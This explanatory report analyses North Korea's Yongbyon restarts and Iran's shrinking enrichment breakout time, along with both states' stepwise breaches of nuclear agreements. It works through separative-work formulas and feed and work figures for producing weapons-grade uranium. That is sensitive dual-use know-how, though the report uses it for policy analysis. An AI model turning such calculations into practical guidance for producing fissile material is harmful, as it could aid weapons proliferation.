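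North Korea's dates fit its stated reprocessing capacity fairly well. At the 375 kg of uranium a day that Yongbyon's managers quoted to Hecker in 2004, seven weeks of work would cover about 18 of the 50 tonnes, or 37%. The full load would take until early September, though the Bulletin reported that equipment improvements had raised capacity by 30% since 2004. Because North Korea supplied both the capacity and the dates, the match shows only that its account is consistent. But outside estimates give a similar end date. At the quick end of their range, six weeks of preparation from 14 April and then three months of reprocessing would also finish in late August.

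The 2009 reprocessing campaign yielded an estimated 7 to 8 kg of plutonium, close to one significant quantity, about four and a half months after the agreement ended. Disablement accounted for very little of that time. In 2003 the same plant, which had been frozen but not disabled, started work about five weeks after North Korea gave notice. Even if restarting it in 2009 took eight weeks, the experts' upper estimate, removing the motors and cutting the steam lines delayed work by only three weeks more than the freeze had.

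### The reactor in 2013

The reactor was still off on 2 April 2013, when North Korea announced that it would restart its Yongbyon facilities, including the reactor (Freeman Spogli Institute, Stanford, *Hecker responds to NKorea's intent to expand nuclear arsenal*, 2013). Hecker expected the restart to take about six months. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, thought it might take less, since nobody knew how much preparation the North Koreans had already done. Both men thought North Korea could do it without foreign help, Daily Maverick reported.

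The obvious obstacle to restarting the reactor was the missing cooling tower. North Korea had blown it up on television in June 2008, with American assistance, the day after handing over its nuclear declaration. Steam is still hot when it leaves the reactor's turbines, and a second stream of water has to carry that heat away. In a cooling tower, this water releases its heat to the air and circulates again. A reactor beside a river can do without a tower by pumping in cold river water and discharging it warm.

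The best-known act of the disablement was the demolition of the cooling tower, but Yongbyon's engineers chose to cool the reactor with river water instead of rebuilding it. They connected the old reactor's cooling system to a pump house that they had already built for the light-water reactor under construction next door. 38 North's *Update on Yongbyon*, based on satellite images from May 2013, found this work almost finished and put the reactor one to two months from start-up. North Korean engineers already knew how to do without a tower. North Korea had helped to build a copy of the reactor in Syria, which Israel bombed in September 2007, and that copy used a riverside pump house and had no tower.

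A satellite photographed white steam above the turbine building on 31 August 2013. 38 North's *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor* (2013) concluded that the reactor was running or about to run. 38 North's *More Evidence That North Korea Has Restarted Its 5 MWe Reactor* (2013) showed pictures of the new drainpipe on the Kuryong River. No warm water was coming out in late July, but there was a little foam at the end of August and a steady stream on 19 September, by which time the generators were probably producing electricity.

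Steam appeared 151 days after the announcement, or just under five months. The work may have taken longer, because satellite images show workers digging holes for two water tanks beside the spent fuel building as early as November 2012. If that was part of the restart, the job took at least nine and a half months, but the tanks may equally have been for the light-water reactor. The longer figure falls within Hecker's 2008 range of 6 to 12 months and the shorter one just below it, which is closer than one would expect after a further five years without a running reactor.

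Outsiders never established where the new fuel came from. The likeliest source is the stock of 12,000 bare rods.

Blowing up the cooling tower also made the reactor harder to watch. In 2003 analysts had confirmed the restart from a steam plume above the tower. After 2013 they had to rely on less obvious signs, such as steam from the turbine hall and foam at the end of a drainpipe. A flood could hide the pipe, as one did in July 2013.

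### Delay or choice?

About 52 months passed between North Korea's exit from the agreement and the first steam at Yongbyon. If disablement accounts for 6 to 12 of those months, the remaining delay of roughly 40 to 46 months had some other cause.

A few technical problems might explain the delay in restarting the reactor. It was more than twenty years old and may have needed parts. The pump house did not exist in 2009, as work on the light-water reactor beside it was still at an early stage in November 2010. But experts thought the staff could have rebuilt the cooling tower in about six months, and after his visit that November, Hecker repeated his view that the reactor and the fuel plant could be working again within about six months. If he was right, North Korea could have restarted the reactor by mid-2011 at the latest, and possibly by early 2010. The 2013 restart, once ordered, took about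 as long as he had forecast.

So most of the gap looks like a choice, though North Korea has never explained it. At about 6 kg of plutonium a year, the country could have produced some 20 to 23 kg in those 40 to 46 months, compared with 3 to 6 kg during the delay that disablement imposed. Producing new plutonium after the restart was also slow. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *North Korea reactor restart sets back denuclearization* reports that Hecker expected the operators to run the fuel for two years, let it cool, and extract 10 to 12 kg within three years of the restart.

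Disablement may have influenced North Korea's decision not to restart the reactor in 2009. If restarting had taken only a few weeks, the government might well have done it. But it faced months of repairs to an old reactor that made less than a bomb's worth of plutonium a year, so it had more reason to put its engineers to work elsewhere. This is speculation, but it fits what they built in the meantime.

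### The machine shop becomes a centrifuge hall

When Hecker toured the fuel fabrication plant in February 2008, he saw eight lathes that crews had unbolted and wrapped in plastic. Arms Control Wonk's *NORK Enrichment Facility* (2010) includes a photograph from the trip that shows the machine shop bare beneath its exhaust ducts. North Korean officials told the delegation on the same visit that they had no enrichment programme.

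On 12 November 2010, Siegfried Hecker's North Korean hosts took him back to the fuel fabrication site at Yongbyon. He described a recently completed enrichment plant with 2,000 centrifuges (Hecker, 2010, *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*). He had expected a couple of dozen (Arms Control Association, 2010, *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*). The machines stood in two halls with a control room he called "ultramodern" (Hecker, 2010, *What I Found in North Korea*). His hosts said the plant was already enriching uranium to make fuel for the light-water reactor, but no outsider could confirm that it was running.

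North Korea had set up the enrichment plant at Yongbyon less than 20 months after the inspectors left. The US director of national intelligence judged in 2011 that it could not have built and started the plant in that time without long earlier development or outside help, and that it probably had other enrichment-related sites. Pakistan's president Pervez Musharraf wrote in his memoirs that the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges and coached its engineers. North Korea could therefore build quickly at Yongbyon because of work done in secret elsewhere, while the declared site provided an empty industrial building in a guarded nuclear complex.

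The disablement agreement covered three plutonium plants and left uranium enrichment for later talks, which never produced an agreement. Hecker estimated that the new enrichment hall had a capacity of 8,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year. The Congressional Research Service notes that the operators could reconfigure it to make about 40 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year. That contains 36 kg of uranium-235, or 1.4 significant quantities, while the old reactor's 6 kg of plutonium is three-quarters of one. While the reactor was idle, North Korea had built a plant that could be reconfigured to produce almost twice as many significant quantities a year.

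### Yongbyon in 2026

North Korea is now pursuing both routes to a bomb at Yongbyon, plutonium and enriched uranium. In April 2026, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi reported a rapid increase in activity at the 5-megawatt reactor and more work at the reprocessing plant and the light-water reactor, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The 5-megawatt reactor, which crews disabled in 2007, is still in use seventeen years after the agreement collapsed, and enrichment has grown far more than plutonium work.

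Satellite images show that workers began building a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon in mid-December 2024 and had largely finished the outside by early June 2025, according to the Washington think tank CSIS (2026). Kim Jong Un visited the plant on 3 June 2026, and state media published photographs. The IAEA matched these with satellite images taken during construction and identified the building in a report dated 28 August and released in September. Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) describes centrifuges on two floors and room for up to 28 cascades. The plant that Hecker saw in 2010 had six cascades of about 330 centrifuges each. If the new cascades are the same size, 28 of them would hold some 9,300 centrifuges. The IAEA could not confirm how many centrifuges there are, how well they work or how much they run, according to Financial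 News (2026).

VERTIC, a London group that studies treaty verification, estimated North Korea's total enrichment capacity at about 91,000 SWU a year, including the new plant. That would produce about 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). This is more than thirteen significant quantities, about eighteen times the reactor's possible plutonium output counted the same way. The total includes Kangson, an enrichment site near Pyongyang where the IAEA says a new annex began operating in January 2026. It also assumes that the new halls are full and working, which nobody outside North Korea can check.

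Grossi told the IAEA's board on 18 November 2026 that workers had also started another extension to the first plant in mid-September and finished its exterior by late October, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The agency has followed all of this from satellite images and published photographs because its inspectors have not been to Yongbyon since April 2009.

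## How did Iran's breakout time fall from a year to a week?

Iran kept its main enrichment plant, at Natanz, running under the 2015 nuclear deal (the JCPOA), whose limits held the country's breakout time at about a year. Iran first exceeded one of those limits on 1 July 2019, nearly fourteen months after the United States left the deal, and by March 2022 an American official put its breakout time at as little as one week. The main reason is that Iran had built up a stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90% used in weapons.

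### The arithmetic of enrichment

An enrichment plant splits one stream of uranium into two. Call the mass of the feed F, the mass of the enriched product E and the mass of the depleted waste, known as tails, T. Write x for the share of uranium-235 in each. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so the masses must balance, and so must the uranium-235:

F = E + T

F·x_F = E·x_E + T·x_T

An operator who knows what product he wants, and how much uranium-235 he is willing to leave in the tails, can solve these for the feed:

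F = E × (x_E − x_T) / (x_F − x_T)

The effort needs one more equation. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), written for a class on nuclear economics, gives the separative work S as

S = E·V(x_E) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

S is in separative work units (SWU) when masses are in kilograms. The value function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the uranium approaches purity in either one, so S measures how much better sorted the two outgoing streams are than the feed. S is also proportional to the total gas flow through an ideal cascade, and therefore to the number of machines and the time they run. A centrifuge's output is therefore given in SWU a year.

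The IAEA's significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. If the plant starts from natural uranium, at 0.711%, and leaves 0.3% in the tails, it needs 27.8 × 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 6,070 kg, of feed, and all but 27.8 kg of that becomes tails. The value function V is 1.758 at 90%, 5.771 at 0.3% and 4.869 at 0.711%. Multiplying each value by its mass and subtracting the feed term from the other two gives roughly 49 + 34,860 − 29,540, or about 5,400 SWU.

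The same calculation gives very different results for uranium that has already been enriched. The last column of the table shows the enrichment work divided by the capacity the JCPOA left Iran, which was 5,060 first-generation (IR-1) centrifuges at 0.9 SWU a year each.

| Feed | Uranium-235 left in tails | Feed needed | Work | Time on the deal's centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 0.3% | 6,070 kg | 5,400 SWU | 14 months |
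| 3.67% | 0.3% | 740 kg | 1,900 SWU | 5 months |
| 20% | 5% | 160 kg | 260 SWU | 3 weeks |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 60 SWU | 5 days |

The fall in breakout time is less surprising given that enrichment removes nearly all the unwanted uranium-238 in the early stages, when the plant has tonnes of gas to process. Natural uranium has 993 atoms of uranium-238 for every 7 of uranium-235 (Henderson 2018, *Technical Implications of Trump's JCPOA Announcement*). For the same 7 atoms of uranium-235, 193 atoms of uranium-238 remain at 3.5% enrichment, 28 at 20%, about five at 60%, and about one at 90%.

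The tails figures rise down the table because an operator with richer feed can accept more waste. Tails enriched to 20% are also good feed for another cascade. Reducing the tails to 0.3% would save about 7 kg of the 60% uranium but double the work to about 126 SWU, which is still only about 2% of the work needed when starting from natural uranium.

### Where the year came from

American negotiators had instructions to extend Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to a former coordinator at the US National Nuclear Security Administration in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) cites Jon Wolfsthal, who served on the National Security Council under Obama, as saying that a year was supposed to be long enough to organise an international response.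 A State Department official also told the service's researchers that the one-year figure had helped in "selling it politically".

The caps put breakout time at roughly a year. Most estimates of the IR-1's real output are a little below 1 SWU a year. Olli Heinonen, writing for the Washington Institute in 2015, gave 0.75 to 1. At 0.9, the 5,060 machines do about 4,550 SWU a year. The permitted 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at 3.67% contains 203 kg of uranium. Enriching all of it to 90% would have taken about 530 SWU and yielded only 7.6 kg. The other 20.2 kg needed would have had to come from natural uranium, which would have taken about 3,890 SWU. The total is 4,420 SWU, or 11.6 months at that rate.

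Neither cap alone would have kept breakout time at a year. With an unlimited stock of uranium enriched to 3.67%, the same 5,060 centrifuges would have needed five months. If Iran had respected the stock cap but kept its roughly 18,000 pre-deal IR-1s, it would have needed a little over three months.

Lincy and Milhollin (2015) also calculated a breakout time of a year in *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, but from different assumptions. They assumed a finished core of 16 kg instead of the IAEA's larger quantity, which reduced the work to about 4,000 SWU. They also rated each IR-1 at 0.79 SWU and assumed Iran would start without its permitted stock of enriched uranium. With low-enriched uranium as feed, they found that the same machines would take 2.9 months, but this would require about 1,050 kg of gas, three and a half times the cap. The two calculations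 agree partly by chance, because the smaller core offsets the weaker centrifuges and the lack of enriched feed.

Henderson's figures gave a shorter breakout time. US government information rates the Pakistani machine on which Iran modelled the IR-1 at about 2 SWU a year, and at that rate 5,000 of them would need around six months. The lower rating is better supported, because it comes from more than a decade of IAEA reports on what Iran's own machines produced.

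The weaker point was the centrifuges in storage. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, called it "laughable" to think that Iran would break out with 5,060 machines and leave some 14,000 spares unused. In Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, Richard Nephew, who had worked on the 2013 interim deal, agreed that Iran would use the spares but argued that it could not do so quickly. Iran had installed about 5,000 centrifuges and then 6,000 in its two fastest years, and carelessly installed machines tend to wreck themselves. Inspectors would also very likely notice the work. Nephew opposed destroying the spares because Iran would then have demanded a factory to replace broken machines, and a legitimate factory would have made a secret one harder to detect.

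Nephew's answer works for the IR-1s but less well for the 1,000 or so stored IR-2ms, second-generation machines that each produce about 3.6 SWU a year. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright and Burkhard estimated breakout times under the deal with a calculator based on computer simulations of Iran's cascades. If Iran reinstalled only IR-1s, at two cascades a month, breakout took 12.4 months. If it also reinstalled the IR-2ms within three months, breakout took seven or eight. They add that senior US Energy Department officials had acknowledged to one of them, more than once, that the official figure left out the IR-2ms. Iran did restart a cascade of IR-2ms early in its breaches of the deal. Seven or eight months was probably the more cautious estimate, and the official one-year figure depended on Iran leaving its best machines in storage.

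### From the first breach to 60%

Iran kept to the limits for a year after the United States left the agreement. On 8 May 2019, President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran no longer considered itself bound by the stockpile cap and would exceed the enrichment cap in 60 days unless the remaining parties delivered sanctions relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*.

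The IAEA recorded the first breach on 1 July 2019, when it measured a stock of 205.0 kg of uranium, 2.2 kg over the limit of 202.8 kg. By the arithmetic above, the excess shortened breakout time by less than a day.

A week later, on 8 July, inspectors confirmed with their online monitors that Natanz was enriching above 3.67%, and Iran told them the level was about 4.5%, according to the IAEA (2019). Albright and Burkhard estimate that raising the feed from 3.5% to 4.5% cuts breakout time by 15 to 20%. It also cuts the gas needed for one bomb from 1,250 kg to 900 kg.

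Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019. The deal had left 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges there, either idle or producing other isotopes, and adding them to the machines at Natanz raised capacity by about a fifth. If the uranium stockpile had stayed at the JCPOA limit, that increase alone would have cut the one-year breakout time by two months. In early January 2020 Iran declared that its programme no longer faced any operational restrictions. The former coordinator, writing in Defense One, refused to estimate the breakout time at that point, arguing that all the inputs were changing and that nobody speculating in public knew the answer.

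By 19 February 2020 there was a better basis for an estimate. Iran had 1,510 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride gas, of which about 1,110 kg, containing 752 kg of uranium, was enriched above 2%. That was roughly the 740 kg in the table's second row, so Iran could now start from low-enriched uranium alone. The scheme that A. Q. Khan's network passed to Iran climbs from natural uranium to 3.5%, then 20%, then 60%, then weapons-grade, and a state with enough 3.5% material can skip the first step. Whether Iran had quite enough depended on the average enrichment of the stock, which outsiders did not know. Albright and Burkhard estimated a breakout time of 3.1 months if the average was 4.5% and 4.6 months if it was 3.5%, and published the midpoint, 3.8 months.

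Iran then started enriching to 20% at Fordow on 4 January 2021, according to the IAEA's *Iran Begins Enriching Uranium to 20 Percent at Fordow* (2021). It learned little from this, because it had enriched to that level before the interim deal and had accumulated about 200 kg of 20% gas by 2013. But breakout time fell as the new stock grew. Once Iran had about 160 kg of uranium at 20%, the remaining enrichment work fell from 1,900 SWU to 260, which even the old centrifuges allowed under the deal could have done in three weeks.

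On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its JCPOA commitments altogether, including the monitoring of its centrifuge workshops and stores, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Inspectors still visited the enrichment halls and counted the centrifuges running there. But they could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran had made, and the agency has since concluded that it can never reconstruct the figure. From then on, every breakout estimate covered only the centrifuges that Iran chose to show.

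In April 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60% for the first time. About 49 kg of uranium at 60% is enough feed for one significant quantity, which takes about 60 more SWU to produce.

Meanwhile, Iran was adding centrifuges. By early February 2021 it had told the IAEA that it would install more IR-6s, a newer model, at Fordow. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) put Iran's operating capacity at 16,600 SWU a year, up from 12,600 a quarter earlier and more than three and a half times what the deal had allowed. By late May 2025, Iran was running 36 cascades of IR-1s, 31 of IR-2ms, 12 of IR-4s and 3 of IR-6s in the main hall at Natanz. At about 170 machines to a cascade, the IR-2ms alone produced about 19,000 SWU a year, four times the output of the whole fleet the JCPOA had allowed.

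Fordow had also been making 60% uranium since November 2022. On 5 December 2024, Iran switched the two IR-6 cascades doing this work from 5% to 20% feed, without changing the machines or the enrichment level of the product. Fordow's output of 60% uranium rose to more than 34 kg a month, enough feed for another bomb about every six weeks. The faster production drew down Iran's stock of 20% uranium. Between 8 February and 16 May 2025, the Fordow cascades consumed 560 kg of 20% gas, while the site made only 68 kg of it.

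On 17 May 2025 Iran's total stock of enriched uranium was 9,247.6 kg, about 45 times the cap. The uranium enriched up to 60% mattered most for breakout. The IAEA estimates that Iran has 440.9 kg of it, enough feed for about nine bombs at 49 kg each.

### The published estimates

Officials and outsiders estimated Iran's breakout time throughout these years, but they did not all use the same method, so it matters who made each estimate and when.

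| Date | Estimated breakout time | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 12 months | US government |
| January 2019 | About 12 months | Dan Coats, US director of national intelligence |
| February 2020 | 3.1 to 4.6 months | Albright and Burkhard |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Kelsey Davenport, Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week | State Department official |
| March 2023 | 10 to 15 days | General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
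| May 2023 | Less than 1 week | Davenport |
| May 2023 | Less than 2 weeks | Naysan Rafati, International Crisis Group |
| September 2023 | 12 days | Institute for Science and International Security |
| May 2025 | "Probably less than one week" | US Defense Intelligence Agency |

The Congressional Research Service collected the official figures from 2022 on. The two from May 2023 appear in *JCPOA Five Years Later*, a set of interviews by the United States Institute of Peace.

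The estimates did not fall steadily. Milley's 10 to 15 days was longer than the week the State Department had estimated a year earlier, although Iran had more 60% uranium by the time he spoke. The wording may explain part of the difference, since the State Department's "as little as" describes the fastest case and Milley gave a range. But the estimates had also stopped depending much on how much uranium Iran had. Three cascades of 174 IR-6s, at 6 SWU a year per centrifuge, would do the last 60 SWU in about a week. At that point, breakout time depends on how many cascades the operators use and how long they take to get them running properly, so a specialist can reasonably estimate five days or fifteen.

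A growing stock still mattered because it raised the number of bombs Iran could make after the first. Valerie Lincy told USIP in May 2023 that Iran could enrich enough uranium for five weapons within three to four weeks. In September the Institute for Science and International Security calculated that Iran could enrich enough for six within a month, one more than it had found in May. The Algemeiner reported this analysis under the headline *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023), but 12 days was the estimated time to make the material for a bomb, not the bomb itself.

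### Stockpile, machines and know-how

Breakout time is calculated here as the enrichment work remaining divided by the rate at which the centrifuges can do it. Under the JCPOA, Iran had 4,420 SWU left to do and a capacity of 4,550 SWU a year. By mid-2025 it had about 60 SWU left, and Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* cites estimates of its total capacity of 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. The remaining work had fallen about seventyfold, and capacity had risen 13 to 22 times. Because the two factors multiply, it is natural to divide the fall in breakout time between them by their logarithms, which attributes about 60% to the stockpile and 40% to the centrifuges.

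Iran's larger stock of enriched uranium would have been enough by itself to cut breakout time from a year to about a week. The old fleet of 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges would have needed only five days to do the remaining 60 SWU of enrichment work, assuming it could do the job. (Henderson notes a belief that IR-1s cannot safely reach 90%, because of the risk of an accidental chain reaction.) With so little work left, adding machines hardly shortens the time, because most of it goes on setting up the cascades and letting them settle. Dividing 60 SWU by a capacity of 60,000 SWU a year gives nine hours, which nobody believes. The added machines by themselves, working from the JCPOA's 300 kg of gas, would have cut breakout time to between 16 and 27 days on paper.

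The new centrifuges still mattered because they produced the stock. Holdren, a physicist, calculates that the 440 kg at 60% took about 55,000 SWU to make, which would have taken the centrifuges allowed under the JCPOA twelve years. The uranium also remains usable after the centrifuges that enriched it are destroyed. In Holdren's example, Iran keeps a quarter of the 60% uranium and 1% of its centrifuges after the strikes of 2025 and 2026. With 1,000 SWU a year, it could then make about 70 kg of bomb-grade uranium in four and a half months, enough for three implosion weapons.

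The equations don't account for know-how. The best evidence of its effect comes from forecasts made during the Biden administration's failed attempt to revive the JCPOA. State Department officials said that a return to all the old limits would leave Iran's breakout time below a year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Davenport told USIP it would be three or four months, compared with twelve under the original deal, even though Iran would have had the same 300 kg of gas and the same 5,060 IR-1s as in 2016.

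To do 4,420 SWU in three and a half months, Iran would need a capacity of about 15,000 SWU a year, more than three times what the permitted IR-1s produce. It would have to add about 1,800 IR-6s on the first day, or more if it added them gradually. This repeats the storage problem of 2015 with much better machines, so some of what officials called knowledge is the ability to produce and install good centrifuges quickly, perhaps including some that inspectors had never counted. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence official, made a similar point in 2021, when he wrote that without this experience Iran would probably have used less efficient machines to break out.

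Davenport divides Iran's breaches along the same line. Iran could quickly undo the early ones (the larger stock, the return to 20% and the restart of Fordow) and learned nothing new from them. The later ones, enrichment to 60% and the large-scale use of IR-2ms and IR-6s, gave its engineers skills that no agreement could take back. Few people expected this in 2018. Henderson wrote the day after the American exit that new centrifuge designs typically take as long as ten years to reach production and may never work. But Iran had already worked on the IR-6 before the deal, and by May 2025 it was running more than 1,200 of them at Fordow alone.

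Which cause matters most therefore depends on the question. The enriched uranium stockpile explains why breakout time was a week in 2025 instead of a month, and the centrifuges explain how Iran built up that stockpile in four years. Know-how matters most to how much breakout time a new agreement could have recovered, though the size of its effect rests on Davenport's estimate and a vaguer official one.

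### What a breakout time omits

The largest omission is the time to build the weapon, and including it makes the fall look less alarming. When the JCPOA talks ended, US intelligence judged that Iran would need about a year for the steps other than making the uranium. Analysts assumed Iran would do these while it enriched, so a finished bomb was also about a year away. In April 2022, with breakout down to a week, a State Department official still estimated that the weapon work would take about one year on the fastest reasonable path. Milley said "several months" in March 2023 without explaining his assumptions. Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026) reported in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* that the American estimate for a complete weapon was nine months just before the June 2025 war. So breakout time had fallen about fiftyfold, while the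 estimated time to a bomb had fallen by about a quarter.

Under the JCPOA, Iran would have needed about as long to produce the uranium for a weapon as to build the weapon itself, and inspectors monitored the uranium every day. By 2022, building the weapon would have taken almost all of the time, and Iran could do that work in workshops that nobody inspects. The Congressional Research Service notes that, based on IAEA reports, Iran does not yet have a viable weapon design or a suitable detonation system, and may lack experience in making uranium metal. In May 2025, the IAEA found that the equipment for making uranium metal at Esfahan was ready to operate but that Iran had not put any nuclear material into it.

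The SWU formula also assumes an ideal cascade, and real ones perform worse. Iran's engineers built most of their cascades to make uranium of 5% or less. To reach 90%, they would have to re-pipe or link them, then run each for a while without drawing off any product, a conditioning step called passivation. Some centrifuges would break, and some uranium would stay in the pipes or go to waste. Lincy and Milhollin allow a 20% loss for processing alone. Albright and Burkhard warn that ideal-cascade calculations like those in the table above seriously underestimate the time for a programme like Iran's, and in one of their cases they add two-thirds of a month for set-up. An extra three weeks made little difference when breakout took a year, but it is most of the total time when the remaining enrichment takes five days.

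The published figures also leave little room for setbacks. Albright and Burkhard call their estimate a realistic minimum, or credible worst case, and say it is not a best guess. They leave out the kinds of delay Iran's programme has often met, arguing that nobody can assign them probabilities and that Iran might also do better than expected. This is a sensible way to plan for danger, but the number is misleading when quoted as a forecast or compared with an estimate that rests on different assumptions.

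All the official figures assume that Iran would use its declared plants. Albright and Burkhard estimated in 2020 that a hidden plant with 3,000 IR-2ms, fed with low-enriched uranium from elsewhere, could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in 3.1 months, slightly faster than the declared sites could at the time. By 2023 the declared sites were several times faster than such a plant, if Iran was willing to be seen using them.

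The definition of breakout can also make Iran look further from a bomb than it was, because it covers only uranium enriched to about 90%. Holdren points out that 60% uranium can explode without further enrichment. In a simple implosion design, it would yield about 2.5 to 4 kilotons, compared with 10 to 15 for the same weight of 93% uranium. Using four times the weight would restore the full yield but make the bomb too heavy for a missile. Iran's 440 kg was enough for four or five bombs of this kind, so its breakout time for them was already zero before the strikes.

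## Why did Iran and North Korea break limits in steps?

Iran and North Korea broke limits in steps because they hoped to win concessions in return for going back into compliance. Iran announced nearly all its breaches in advance and spread the main ones over two years. North Korea reversed its disablement work in 2008 one piece at a time, in front of American and IAEA monitors. In this kind of calibrated noncompliance, a state exceeds a limit slightly, says publicly what it wants in return for going back, and threatens to go further if its demands aren't met. A small breach gives opponents little reason to attack or to restore every sanction at once. The breach also has to be reversible, because the state is offering to undo it.

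### Iran's sixty-day plan

On 8 May 2019, a year to the day after the United States left the nuclear deal, Iran's Supreme National Security Council set out its terms in a statement that Iran Watch's *SNSC in a Statement Addressing Nuclear Deal Parties* (2019) reproduces in full. Iran would immediately stop observing the caps on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water. Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China had sixty days to restore Iran's banking and oil trade. If they failed, Iran would also drop the limits on enrichment and stop modernising the Arak reactor, then suspend other commitments "step by step". If they met its demands, Iran would resume the commitments it had suspended. The council also promised a strong response if anyone referred the matter to the UN Security Council.

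*If Time Runs Out Again* (2019), by JINSA, a Washington group that opposed the deal, describes Iran's plan as a new violation every sixty days unless the other parties offset American sanctions. Iran kept closely to that timetable. Sixty-day intervals from 8 May 2019 end on 7 July, 5 September, 4 November and 3 January 2020. Iran passed the 3.67% enrichment limit in the week of the first date. It began enriching with advanced centrifuges at the Natanz pilot plant in September and restarted Fordow in November, according to *Exploiting America's Declining Pressure*, a timeline by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which favours a hard line on Iran. On 5 January it dropped its remaining limits, according to World Nuclear News' *Iranian parliament orders increase in uranium enrichment*.

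Iran's first steps were mild. Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces Countermoves on Nuclear Deal* (2019) judged that exceeding the two stock caps posed no near-term proliferation risk. The caps were also about to become harder to keep, because Iran had stayed under them partly by selling its surplus abroad. A week earlier, the Trump administration had revoked the sanctions waivers for foreign buyers, according to the National Iranian American Council. Iran could still have diluted the extra uranium or made less of it. Instead, it announced on 17 June that it had quadrupled production.

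President Hassan Rouhani said Iran was not leaving the deal, and Iran based its legal claim on two of the deal's paragraphs. Paragraph 26 records that Iran would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Paragraph 36 allows a party to take a complaint to a joint commission and then to foreign ministers, and to suspend its own commitments if that fails. The council's statement cited two commission meetings at deputy level and two at ministerial level.

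Iran's claim to be acting within the deal was stronger than its critics allowed, since the United States had plainly reimposed the sanctions described in paragraph 26. But the sentence Iran relied on in that paragraph records Iran's own position, and the other governments did not thereby agree that any particular breach was justified. Britain, France and Germany called Iran's conduct "non-compliance". Whatever its legal merit, the claim helped Iran bargain, because Iran could keep inspectors in place and present every breach as something it would undo once the others met their commitments.

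### The law of December 2020

Rouhani's plan let his government choose the timing and size of each step, but parliament, where conservatives and hardliners had a majority, took much of that choice away. On 27 November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, one of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. Two days later 232 of the 246 members present backed a bill on "double urgency" terms, according to Tasnim's *Iranian MPs Discuss Bill on Strategic Action for Lifting of Sanctions* (2020). The killing did not inspire the bill, which members had been working on for weeks, but it probably sped it up, according to Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law*. World Nuclear News' *Iran plans to enrich uranium to 20%* dates a first approval to 3 November, and Iran News' *Gearing up for 'strategic' measure to counter sanctions* reports a vote of 196 to 6 to treat the bill as urgent.

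The Iran Primer's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment* translates into English a law that ordered Iran's atomic energy organisation to start enriching uranium to 20% immediately and to store at least 120 kg of it a year. The organisation had three months to start using 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, five months to open a uranium metal plant at Isfahan, and a year to start using 1,000 of the newer IR-6 centrifuges. If the other parties had not restored Iran's oil sales and banking within two months, the government had to end all inspections beyond those required by its basic safeguards agreement. Officials who refused to carry out the law faced criminal penalties.

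Rouhani opposed the bill as harmful to diplomacy. The Guardian Council, the clerics and jurists who can veto legislation, did little to soften it beyond extending the deadline for sanctions relief from one month to two. Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif promised that the government would obey the law, but said there was a "very easy" remedy, which was for the United States and Europe to return to full compliance.

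Iran gave the IAEA the same message in a note published as *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). It called the law a "calibrated strategic reaction" to Trump's measures and blamed sanctions, sabotage at Natanz and the killing of Fakhrizadeh. It also said it could reverse everything if the others lifted sanctions.

The law made Iran's threats more believable, because foreign governments could no longer hope to talk Rouhani out of the next step, but it made his promise to reverse the steps less believable. Before the government could declare the terms met, it had to report to parliament, whose committees would assess whether the other side had complied. The law also called for an end to military and human rights sanctions, which the 2015 deal had left in place.

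### "Action for action" at Yongbyon

North Korea had used the same method in 2008 over a much smaller demand. It wanted the United States to remove it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism, as it expected under the October 2007 disablement agreement. When promised heavy oil arrived late that winter, the operators cut the unloading of the reactor from 80 fuel rods a day to 30, which extended the time needed to empty it from 100 days to about nine months.

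On 26 June 2008 North Korea handed over its declaration. The Bush administration then insisted on a protocol for checking it before any delisting. *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant* (Crail, 2008) reports that the United States asked, in a draft protocol, for full access to any site, declared or not. Hyun Hak Bong, a North Korean foreign ministry official, replied that the October agreement did not call for verification. He compared the proposal to the inspections that preceded the invasion of Iraq. The American negotiator Christopher Hill argued that a declaration without a protocol was "only half the obligation".

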